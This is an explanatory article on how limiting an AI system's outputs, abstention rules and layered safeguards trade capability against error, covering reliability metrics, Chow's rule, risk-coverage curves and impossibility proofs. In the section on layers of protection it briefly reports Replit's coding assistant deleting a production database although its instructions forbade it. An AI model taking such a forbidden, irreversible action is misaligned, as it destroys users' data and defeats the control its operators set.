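# How limiting an AI system's outputs and adding error rules changes what it can do and how often it is wrong

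## What does it mean to limit an AI system's outputs, and how are the gains and losses measured?

Developers can reduce an AI system's mistakes by limiting what it may produce or by adding rules for handling its outputs. A limit might allow only a yes or a no instead of an essay, or only a choice from a short list of permitted actions. Rules can leave the outputs open but withhold, check, repeat or hand over some of them. Both methods usually have drawbacks, since a limit that stops a wrong answer may stop a right one too, and a check takes time, computing power or somebody's attention. Developers need to know how large these drawbacks are and when fewer mistakes justify them.

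Much of the evidence concerns language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. They produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, such as searching the web, editing a file or issuing a refund. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model together with the chat window, web connection, filters and other software around it. Many of the important limits are in that surrounding software, so two products that use the same model can have quite different error rates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues worry most about errors by agents, because an agent acts directly and people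 have fewer chances to step in.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what share of tasks a system can complete correctly and how difficult those tasks are. Reliability is how rarely the outputs it releases are wrong and how consistent they are across attempts.

Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in how consistently they handle the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and refuses it twice. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successful runs, p, and compute (2p − 1)². The result is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed and half fail. If approval was the right answer, the refund agent scores 0.04. An agent that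 always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40 scores 1. If the refund agent succeeds three times in five on every request, both agents have an accuracy of 60%. An employer could limit the consistent agent to the 60 tasks it completes, assuming someone can tell which they are, but the refund agent has no set of tasks that it always gets right.

Measured systems fall somewhere between failing at random and always failing the same tasks. The Princeton group ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk, using 26 tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. An agent with the same accuracy but an equal chance of failing every task would score only about 0.48 over five runs, so GPT-5.5's failures must cluster on a minority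 of the tasks. That helps anyone who wants to block those tasks, though 26 tasks is a small sample. On a second benchmark, evidently GAIA, which tests web browsing and file handling, Princeton University's *Agent* page for the same model lists an accuracy of 62.8%. A broader consistency score, which also covers the path taken and the resources used, was 0.61, compared with 0.84 for the airline desk. The safety score rose slightly, from 0.96 to 1.00. The two benchmarks check for different violations, so that rise is weak evidence of safer behavior, but it does illustrate that accuracy, consistency and safety have to be measured separately.

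Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. One explanation they offer is that τ-bench's airline desk has a fixed set of tools and a narrow range of valid actions, which makes steady behaviour easier. If so, this is indirect evidence that restriction helps. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and many other ways, and the study did not vary restriction alone on a single task, so this explanation remains a guess.

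Reliability is worth treating separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent, which would make separate treatment unnecessary, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

Reliability engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability, the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition does not yet transfer to agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. The range of requests it may receive is also open-ended, and its working conditions keep changing. Restricting a system's outputs reduces some of these difficulties. A program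 that can only sort letters into five trays has a short list of possible failures, and an engineer can estimate how often each occurs.

### Restrictions and rules

An output restriction is a limit that developers set in advance on what a system can output, such as a format, a range or a list of permitted actions. For example, a drop-down calendar on a booking form does not let the customer enter 31 February. An error-management rule withholds, checks, repeats or hands over an output while the system runs. Banks use one when they hold an unusual card payment until the customer confirms it.

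A case involving Air Canada's website chatbot illustrates the difference between restricting outputs and managing errors. The chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the airline's policy excluded refunds after travel. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rabanser and colleagues, who recount the case, note that the system gave no signal of uncertainty and had no way to defer to an authoritative source. An output restriction would have let the chatbot answer fare questions only by quoting the policy page, which would have prevented it from answering even easy ones that the page did not cover. An error-management rule would have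 passed the question to an employee whenever the chatbot's answer looked doubtful. This takes staff time and fails when a wrong answer does not look doubtful.

Many real arrangements combine a cap on what a system may do alone with a handover for everything beyond that cap. One example policy from Rabanser and colleagues forbids an agent to pay refunds above $500 without a supervisor.

### Coverage and the two error rates

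Suppose a system receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and withholds an answer on the remaining 30. Three measures describe the result.

- Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers or acts: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- Selective error is the share of wrong outputs among those it releases: 10 of 70, or 14.3%.
- Overall error is the share of wrong outputs among all cases: 10 of 100, or 10%.

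Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the selective error. A manager who wants to know how many mistakes will reach customers per hundred enquiries needs the overall error, and also needs to know what happens to the 30 questions that are still unanswered.

"Accuracy" can mean the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, here 60%, or the share of its answers that are correct, here 85.7%. Publications do not always make clear which one they report. Benchmarks commonly use the first, so a system gains by guessing. The table compares the system above with two that never abstain, meaning they never decline to answer or act.

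| System | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy over all questions | Coverage | Selective error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Always answers, with luckier guesses | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% | 100% | 35% | 35% |

Ranking the three systems by accuracy puts the lucky guesser first and ties the other two, though one of them makes four times as many mistakes as the other. For a system that always answers, selective error is one minus accuracy, so the distinction matters only when a system can decline to answer. Selective error means little without coverage, because a system that answers one easy question correctly and refuses the other 99 has a selective error of zero but is nearly useless.

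None of these measures accounts for how serious a mistake is, and the same 10% error rate can consist of misfiled letters or of wrong payments. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Their safety score therefore multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the breaches are, and subtracts the result from 1. For GPT-5.5 on the airline desk, Princeton University reports breaches in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. That gives a reassuring-looking score of 0.96. The exact values deserve some caution because an AI judge graded the breaches.

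### Three effects of a restriction

Measuring a limit's gains and losses requires knowing what the system would have done without it. Suppose the same system, with no limits, answers all 100 questions and gets 72 right and 28 wrong.

In the best case, a restriction removes only wrong outputs. The drop-down calendar does this because it includes every correct date. If such a restriction blocks 18 of the 28 wrong answers, overall error falls from 28% to 10%, and capability is unchanged because the system still gives all 72 right answers.

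More often, a restriction also removes right outputs. It could produce the system with 60 right answers, 10 wrong and 30 withheld, if 18 of the withheld answers were wrong and 12 were right. Those 12 are false refusals, outputs withheld although they were correct and acceptable. Overall error is 10%, the same as in the best case, so the error rate alone does not show that this limit also removed a sixth of the system's correct answers.

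Rules that withhold doubtful outputs nearly always have this effect because they rely on a confidence score, a number used to rank outputs by how likely they are to be right, and the ranking is rarely perfect. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. They then paired successes with failures and counted how often the success had the higher rating. For GPT-5.5 on the airline desk, it did in 72% of pairs. A cut-off could separate right from wrong completely only if that figure were 100%. Scores can also be accurate on average without helping to decide which answers to withhold. If an agent is right 70% of the time and rates every answer at 70%, its ratings match its overall accuracy but are the same for right and wrong answers.

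Finally, a restriction can change which output the system chooses. The limit blocks the output that the system would have released, and the system releases another in its place. This happens in constrained decoding, where software blocks every next token that would break a required format. The replacement may be better or worse. Suppose 9 wrong answers become right and 5 right answers become wrong. The number of right answers rises from 72 to 76 and coverage stays at 100%, but a user who depended on the 5 answers that became wrong is worse off.

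Totals alone cannot separate these effects, so the researcher has to run the system with and without the limit on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Language models need several runs under each condition because their results can change between identical runs. Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency even after switching off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. For the models that allowed this, they attribute the inconsistency to causes such as rounding in the hardware's arithmetic. With only one run per condition, a researcher could mistake this variation for an effect of the limit.

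### Layers of protection

People who write about AI often call all such measures "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), an announcement of a white paper on the subject, asks whether this picture is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways of controlling risk. A guardrail is a single barrier at the edge of the road that helps only after the driver has lost control. Engineers also consider whether they can remove the hazard itself, for example by building the road without a bend.

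*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on CERN's Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, sets out the usual order of safety measures. Engineers first try to eliminate or reduce the hazard, then make the design itself safer, then add barriers that prevent an accident, automatic protection, barriers that reduce the consequences, procedures for staff, and finally protective equipment and emergency response. Restricting an AI system's permitted actions belongs near the start of this sequence, and withholding or handing over a doubtful output belongs further along. The order matters particularly for agents. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering at run time usually cannot by itself make an agent with broad access to tools safe, partly because some harms cannot be undone once the agent has acted. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident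 in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. Without permission to delete the database, the assistant could not have done so even if it ignored the instruction.

Several layers of safeguards protect better than one only if they fail on different occasions. Bengio and colleagues define defence-in-depth as multiple layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain when one fails. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together let through 1%. If both miss the same errors, they let through 10%, and the second check adds nothing. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* treats its layers as complementary without assuming that they are statistically independent or equally effective. This caution matters for AI because a developer may well use one language model to check the output of another with similar training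 and blind spots.

AI companies have moved towards layered safeguards. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a common arrangement that screens inputs, sends risky requests to more cautious modes, enforces a structure on the output, monitors the result and validates an agent's actions, while people continuously test it by trying to break it. It also notes that the assurance these layers give is mostly empirical, since they detect and reduce failures but rarely guarantee that none will occur.

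## Is there a proof that a system cannot be both error-free and widely competent?

In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). This was a remark, not a theorem, but Turing had proved a related result in 1936, that no mechanical method can decide, for every mathematical proposition, whether it is provable. In his preferred form of the proof, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he imagined a machine that could tell from any machine's description whether that machine would go on printing digits forever. He then derived a contradiction by applying the imagined machine to its own description. Any real machine built for such a task must therefore get some cases wrong or leave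 them unanswered.

Since 2024, several researchers have tried to make Turing's remark precise for AI. They have produced some proofs and one conjecture, but they define "error-free" and "competent" quite differently. These differences cause much of the disagreement about what this work implies for real systems.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as a person

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of the following properties.

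- Accuracy: every answer that the system gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- Trust: some group of people assume that the system is accurate. They may rely on a proof or on test results, and they may be mistaken.
- Human-level reasoning: whenever a person can prove the solution to a task, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The main example is the task of deciding whether a computer program always finishes or can run forever. Suppose a system A answers "finishes", "does not always finish" or "don't know". In the simplest version of the proof, A always gives one of these answers, and always the same one for the same program. Somebody then writes a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers "finishes", G enters an endless loop. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. The argument then has four steps.

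1. If A answered "finishes", G would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A never gives this answer.
2. A therefore outputs something else, which makes G stop.
3. Since G stops, "does not always finish" would also be wrong. An accurate A has to output "don't know".
4. People who assume that A is accurate can follow these steps and conclude that G finishes. They have solved a task that A cannot solve.

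Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof also covers systems that behave randomly. An accurate system of this kind has no chance of giving the right answer about its own version of G.

The person needs to trust A only in the last step. Without that trust, they can prove only that G finishes if A is accurate. A could prove this too, but even with the assumption that it is accurate, it could not answer "finishes", because G would then loop and make the answer false. The person can use that assumption to conclude that G finishes, without understanding programs any better than A does.

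The argument closely follows Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough to express arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. His example amounts to "this system does not prove this statement". A mathematician who assumes the system is consistent can see that the statement is true, much as a person who trusts A can see that G finishes. The use of programs that may never stop comes from Turing.

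The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds can do things no machine can. Critics mainly object that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan make a narrower claim and say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general. Still, their definition of human-level reasoning sets the system a test that people don't face, because the system must solve a puzzle made from its own code and no person has to solve one made from their own brain. A second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could solve G as easily as a person could, though it would fail on a puzzle made from its own code. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that developers could train an improved A to handle G, but reply that the improved system would have a new G.

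Under mild conditions, the theorem also applies to deciding whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, so no accurate and trusted safety checker can approve every program that its users can prove harmless. Allowing some error does not help much either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and, whenever it does not abstain, answers "halts" with a probability within 0.25 of the program's real chance of halting. Any such system still always abstains on some program that provably halts at least 99% of the time.

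All of this concerns the worst case. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve very many interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that self-referential tasks may become plausible for general-purpose systems. One example would be a coding agent checking software that calls the same agent, although such software is not usually written to contradict the agent's verdict.

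### Answering the same question in any wording

A system can also be error-free on a set of problems but stop being so once people are allowed to rephrase them. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, define consistent reasoning as giving correct answers to different sentences that describe the same problem. They regard it as a basic part of human intelligence. For example, people give the same answer to "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?"

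In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments. The treatments deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, and the AI has to choose how long to run each one to minimize the total time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the best plan is two seconds of the faster treatment and none of the slower one. Changing the rates gives a collection of problems, and each rate can appear in many forms, such as a fraction or a computer program that calculates it to any requested precision.

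Bastounis and colleagues prove that if every problem has one fixed wording, some AI, which they call SpecialBot, answers all of them correctly. Given any other wording, it may produce no answer, but it never produces a wrong one. If SpecialBot had to answer every wording of the same problems, it would err infinitely often, however much time and memory it had. In this case, restricting how people may phrase a question provably removes all errors. Replacing a free-text box with a form that has fixed fields is a similar restriction.

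A simplified version shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose two programs print the rates digit by digit, and the first thousand digits agree. If the rates are equal, any division of the time is equally good, but if they differ at the next digit, only one treatment should run. An AI that must answer has to stop reading at some point. Someone who knows its code can write the programs so that their digits agree until then and afterwards differ in a way that makes the AI's answer wrong. In this version, the mistake would lengthen the treatment by far too little for anyone to notice, so a mathematically wrong answer need not be harmful.

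Bastounis and colleagues show how to write down N wordings on which a given AI fails. Each is at most length(AI) + ε + log(N) long, where length(AI) is the length of the AI's program and ε is no more than 3,300 if the programming language is MATLAB. If the program includes a large language model's billions of numerical parameters, this bound allows questions much longer than anything a user would type. Shorter failing questions exist too. But failing "infinitely often" does not imply any particular error rate, because a system could fail on infinitely many questions that together make up a negligible share of those people ask.

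The paper also shows that determining whether this AI has erred is strictly harder than solving the original problems. This is partly because a problem can have several correct answers, so a checker that has one of them still cannot determine whether a different answer is wrong. No randomised checker can detect the errors with a probability above one half on all inputs.

A system can be both error-free and widely competent if it is allowed to abstain. Bastounis and colleagues prove that there is an AI that takes any wording of a problem and a time limit, and within that limit either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or outputs "I don't know". It answers any problem that has a single correct answer if the time limit is long enough. It always abstains on the only problem in the collection that has several correct answers. More time therefore raises coverage while selective error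 stays at zero.

### The error rate that pretraining produces

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive an error rate for ordinary facts and do not need questions designed to defeat a particular system. They study base models. A base model has gone through pretraining, which fits it to the statistics of a large body of text, but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. Their idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If a model's probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones, it will produce some of the false ones. The bound is:

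err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that an output of the model is an error.
- V is the set of valid outputs and E is the set of plausible but wrong ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of outputs in each set.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half consists of errors drawn evenly from E. The model accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it.
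- δ compares the model's output with the training text. It is the difference between the shares of the two that consist of statements the model accepts.

The proof adds up two kinds of mistake on the test. Each error the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in its output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepted errors are at least twice as common in the output as in the test.

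The model can also reject valid statements. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. Because the model's output matches the training text to within δ, about 30% of its output must also be statements it rejects. Valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, since there are no more than |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The other rejected statements must be errors. For a question about somebody's birthday, the valid outputs are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If δ is 1%, at least 28% of the output is wrong.

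The bound is informative only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it small, because if δ were above zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would fit the training text better. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which is the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies.

Birthdays also illustrate what happens when facts follow no pattern, so that a model cannot work out one from the others. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses another idea of Turing's, a method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the facts appear once, roughly a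 fifth of later questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model answers these about as often as such questions are answered in the training text, and it can only guess.

The 20% bound is approximate because Kalai and colleagues subtract δ, a small term for the number of possible dates, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is 12 percentage points, which would weaken the bound considerably. With a billion, it is half a point. They also describe an efficient, calibrated algorithm that errs only slightly more often than the bound requires, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

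A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model's output looks nothing like the training text, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations, their term for plausible falsehoods, are inevitable for language models in general. Abstention suits the birthday case well, because a model that withheld its answer for every person missing from its training text would lose only the one guess in 365 that happened to be right. In practice, though, the model has to recognise which people are missing, and later training often discourages abstention because common tests reward guessing.

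A better model can lower err_iiv, and therefore the bound, wherever the facts follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of old language models that chose each word from the previous two. When the pronoun is at the start of the sentence, such a model cannot use it to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", so it errs at least half the time on an even mixture of the two. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this limitation. However, the proof assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, so real error rates may well be higher.

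### Avoiding invalid output or covering everything valid

A system can avoid errors without abstaining if it keeps to a small range of safe outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study what a system loses by doing this. In this work, a "language" is a set of valid strings of symbols, and a model has to produce new valid strings after seeing examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise the results as a conflict between consistency (avoiding invalid outputs) and breadth (producing the full variety of valid ones). For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce invalid strings or miss part of the valid range, a failure called mode collapse.

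A simple example shows the conflict. Suppose a model sees 2, 4, 8 and 16 and has to continue with other valid numbers. The rule might be "powers of two" or "even numbers". If the model produces only powers of two, it makes no errors under either rule, but it will never produce 6 or 10, which are valid under the second. Producing 6 would give it more breadth, but would be an error if the rule is "powers of two". More examples may settle this case, but the results concern collections of languages in which uncertainty about the rule can persist.

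Coverage and selective error do not measure this loss of variety. A model that answers every request with one of a few safe outputs has full coverage and no errors. Whether the loss matters depends on the use. Someone who needs a working program usually needs only one, while a chemist looking for candidate drugs wants many different ones. Abstaining does not help the chemist, because withholding outputs cannot add variety.

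### Floridi's conjecture

In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025), the philosopher Luciano Floridi conjectures that there is a universal constant k such that C(M) · S(M) ≤ k for every "sufficiently expressive" system M. The certainty C(M) is one minus the system's error probability on the input where it does worst, so a system with a C of 1 never errs. The scope S(M) is K(I) + K(O), where I is the set of possible inputs, O is the set of possible outputs, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes something.

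The formula fails on Floridi's own example of a system with a narrow scope, a calculator for single-digit arithmetic. If the calculator never errs, C is 1, and since Floridi states that k is below 1, S would have to be below 1 too. But Kolmogorov complexity is normally a whole number of bits, and describing the calculator's inputs and outputs takes more than one. For a system with a scope of only 100 bits, C could not exceed 0.01, which means an error probability of at least 99% on its worst input.

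Floridi exempts trivial devices, and the calculator may be one of them. But he also cites programs verified with Coq, a tool for checking mathematical proofs, as examples of high certainty, and these are far from trivial and also have a scope of more than one bit. Raising k would not solve the problem. A program that only returns its input unchanged never errs, and its permitted inputs can be a list of strings so irregular that S exceeds any chosen k. Floridi could call this program trivial too, but then the conjecture depends almost entirely on the phrase "sufficiently expressive", for which he gives no exact test.

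Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of breadth. The set of all texts of up to a million characters is huge but has a very short description, while a list of a thousand random numbers needs a long one. By this measure, a system that accepts any of those texts could have a narrower scope than one that accepts only the thousand numbers.

Floridi has corrected the mathematics once, after Alberto Messina pointed out errors. Messina also suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon information, which measures how uncertain one is about which item will occur. Floridi agrees that this would be more practical but leaves it to Messina to develop. This change alone would not justify a k below 1, since one pair of digits drawn from 100 equally likely pairs already carries 6.6 bits.

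The informal claim is more plausible than the formula. Floridi points to long-standing results in logic and machine learning in which broader tasks make guarantees harder to obtain, though he would guess that the conjecture is an empirical regularity, not a theorem. The conjecture also leads him to suggest putting a small verified component inside a larger fallible system, which is reasonable whether or not anyone repairs the inequality. For example, a car might use a neural network to interpret camera images and a separate braking controller that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions.

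### What the proofs leave possible

None of the proofs rules out an error-free system for a short list of questions with known answers. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The impossibility results assume an unlimited supply of tasks, a deliberately constructed worst case, or, for the bound on pretraining, a model that closely imitates its training text.

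However, limiting a system to a finite task guarantees complete and correct answers only if the system has enough time to work through it. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider whether a program stops within T steps, which anyone can settle by running it for that long. For any T, they construct a program that does not stop in time, and there is a short proof that it doesn't. An accurate, trusted system with slightly fewer than T steps to compute its answer must still output "don't know" for that program.

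Abstaining prevents errors in most of these settings, but the amount of competence lost varies widely. A model loses almost none by abstaining on birthdays it has never seen, provided it can recognise them. In the setting of Bastounis and colleagues, the system gives up the answer to one problem, plus the answers to those that need more time than the user allows. In Panigrahy and Sharan's setting, abstaining is itself the loss of competence, because the system withholds an answer that the people who trust it can prove. Their theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often a system would meet one in ordinary use.

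## When should a system decline to answer?

Declining to answer avoids a possible mistake but gives up a possible right answer. In a 1957 paper on machines that recognise characters, C. K. Chow worked out when this exchange is worthwhile. His rule depends only on the chance that an answer is right and how bad a mistake would be. In 1970 he described how the error rate falls as such a machine declines to identify more characters.

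### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining scores 0. If p is the chance that the system's best answer is right, answering scores on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above 0 when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the system should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The threshold is 0.5 if the penalty for a mistake equals the gain from a right answer (λ = 1), 0.75 if the penalty is three times the gain, and 0.9 if it is nine times the gain. Many publications use another scale, on which the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses this scale to state Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the most likely answer has a chance of 1 − c or less. The two versions agree when c = 1/(1 + λ).

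This example divides 1,000 cases into five equal bands. The last three columns show what each band adds to the score if the system answers the cases in it.

| Chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 198 | 2 | 196 | 192 | 180 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 10 | 180 | 160 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 170 | 30 | 140 | 80 | −100 |
| 0.65 | 130 | 70 | 60 | −80 | −500 |
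| 0.40 | 80 | 120 | −40 | −280 | −1,000 |
| All cases | 768 | 232 | 536 | 72 | −1,320 |

With λ = 3, the system should answer only the cases in the top three bands. It then answers 600 cases, 558 correctly and 42 incorrectly, and the score rises from 72 to 432. Declining the other 400 cases loses 210 right answers and avoids 190 wrong ones. This is still worthwhile because a wrong answer lowers the score three times as much as a right answer raises it.

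Abstaining helps little when the error penalty λ is small. With λ = 1, the system scores 536 if it answers every case and 576 if it answers only 800, of which it gets 688 right. With λ = 9, answering only 400 cases, of which it gets 388 right, raises the score from −1,320 to 280. A system can also abstain too often. If a developer sets the threshold at 0.75 when λ is 1, the system scores 516, less than it would by answering everything.

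Abstaining may also have a value a other than 0, which changes the threshold to (λ + a)/(1 + λ). Suppose λ is 3 and a competent person takes over promptly, so that an abstention earns half a point. The threshold rises to 0.875, and the system should hand over the 0.85 band as well. If an abstention loses half a point, perhaps because the customer gives up, the threshold falls to 0.625 and the system should answer the 0.65 band.

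### The risk–coverage curve

Often nobody knows λ in advance, or different users have different values. Researchers therefore look at every threshold at once. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (2010) made the trade-off between coverage and error a subject of its own, usually called selective classification or selective prediction. Its standard picture is the risk–coverage curve, which shows the selective error at each level of coverage as the threshold moves. In the example, the curve passes through these points:

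| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective error | 1% | 3% | 7% | 14% | 23.2% |

The first abstentions are the most useful. Withholding the weakest band of answers prevents 120 mistakes and loses 80 right answers. Withholding the next band prevents 70 and loses 130, and withholding the third prevents 30 and loses 170. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces this pattern of diminishing returns to Chow's 1970 analysis.

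The area under the curve is the average selective error over all levels of coverage. In the example, it is about 0.077. If the system chose at random which cases to withhold, its selective error would stay at 23.2% and the area would be 0.232. A perfect ranking, which puts every right answer above every wrong one, would give an area of about 0.029. The area could not reach zero because the system still releases all 232 mistakes at full coverage.

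This measure can give too much weight to a single confident mistake. If the top-ranked answer is wrong, the curve starts at an error of 100%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends plotting the wrong answers released as a share of all cases instead. The area under that curve is

(1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is the accuracy at full coverage. AUROC is the measure that Rabanser and colleagues used for GPT-5.5's confidence ratings, the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. In the example AUROC is 0.83, and the two terms are 0.030 and 0.027. A perfect ranking would remove the first term. Only a more accurate system could reduce the second.

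### Why the ranking can matter more than accuracy

A second system might be right 85% of the time, against 76.8% for the system in the example, but give every case the same confidence score. Its scores then can't separate right answers from wrong ones. With λ = 3 it should answer everything and scores 400, less than the first system's 432. With λ = 9 it should answer nothing and scores 0, while the first system scores 280. The more accurate system scores higher only when the penalty for mistakes is low, as with λ = 1, where it scores 700 against 576. So a good confidence ranking makes up for lower accuracy when the penalty is high and abstaining is acceptable.

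*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that when two models are equally accurate, one has the better risk–coverage curve throughout if and only if its confidence scores are better throughout at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### When the system only estimates its chances

Chow assumed that the true chances are known. A real system has only a confidence score, which in neural networks is often the probability the network assigns to its chosen answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this score in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and showed how to set a threshold that keeps the error below a chosen limit. Sarkar, Li and colleagues state in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) that this score is the best possible one if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies.

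Suppose instead that the system in the example is overconfident and reports 0.90 for the band whose true chance is 0.65. With λ = 3, a developer who applies the 0.75 threshold to the reported numbers will release that band and lose 80 points. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and that other researchers have proposed a separate threshold for each class to compensate.

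However, the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cut-off of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), adds that an accurate ranking is often enough. The developer can test the system on cases with known answers and choose the cut-off that gives the best results. In the overconfident example, this test would show that answers rated 0.90 are right only 65% of the time. But changing the cut-off can't fix scores that rank the cases in the wrong order.

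Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, which the model cannot separate well, from novel ones, which differ greatly from its training data. Many standard classifiers learn only the border between two classes, so their scores do not show whether an input resembles the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can therefore label a photograph of a lorry as a cat or a dog with very high confidence. Developers can add a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before the classifier runs. This filter works with any classifier, but it usually misses ambiguous cases because it does not use the classifier's output.

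### Asking a model to check its own answer

One way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it whether its answer is correct. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with five small open models. Each model chose the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, and the probability this method gave to that option was the first confidence score. Phalod then showed each model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of "True" against "False" as the second score. Both scores applied to the same answers, so any difference in selective error came only from how the scores ranked those answers.

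The largest gain came from Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, where the model answered 60.2% correctly. The self-check raised AUROC from 0.555, barely better than chance, to 0.886. When the system withheld the least confident fifth of the answers, 36.9% of the remaining answers were wrong with the original score and 27.1% with the self-check. Even a perfect ranking would have left an error rate of about 24.8%, because 39.8% of all the answers were wrong and the system withheld only 20%. When it withheld half the answers, the self-check reduced the error rate from 36.2% to 12.1%. If a user could tolerate a 10% error rate, the model could answer 46% of the questions with the self-check, compared with 1% before.

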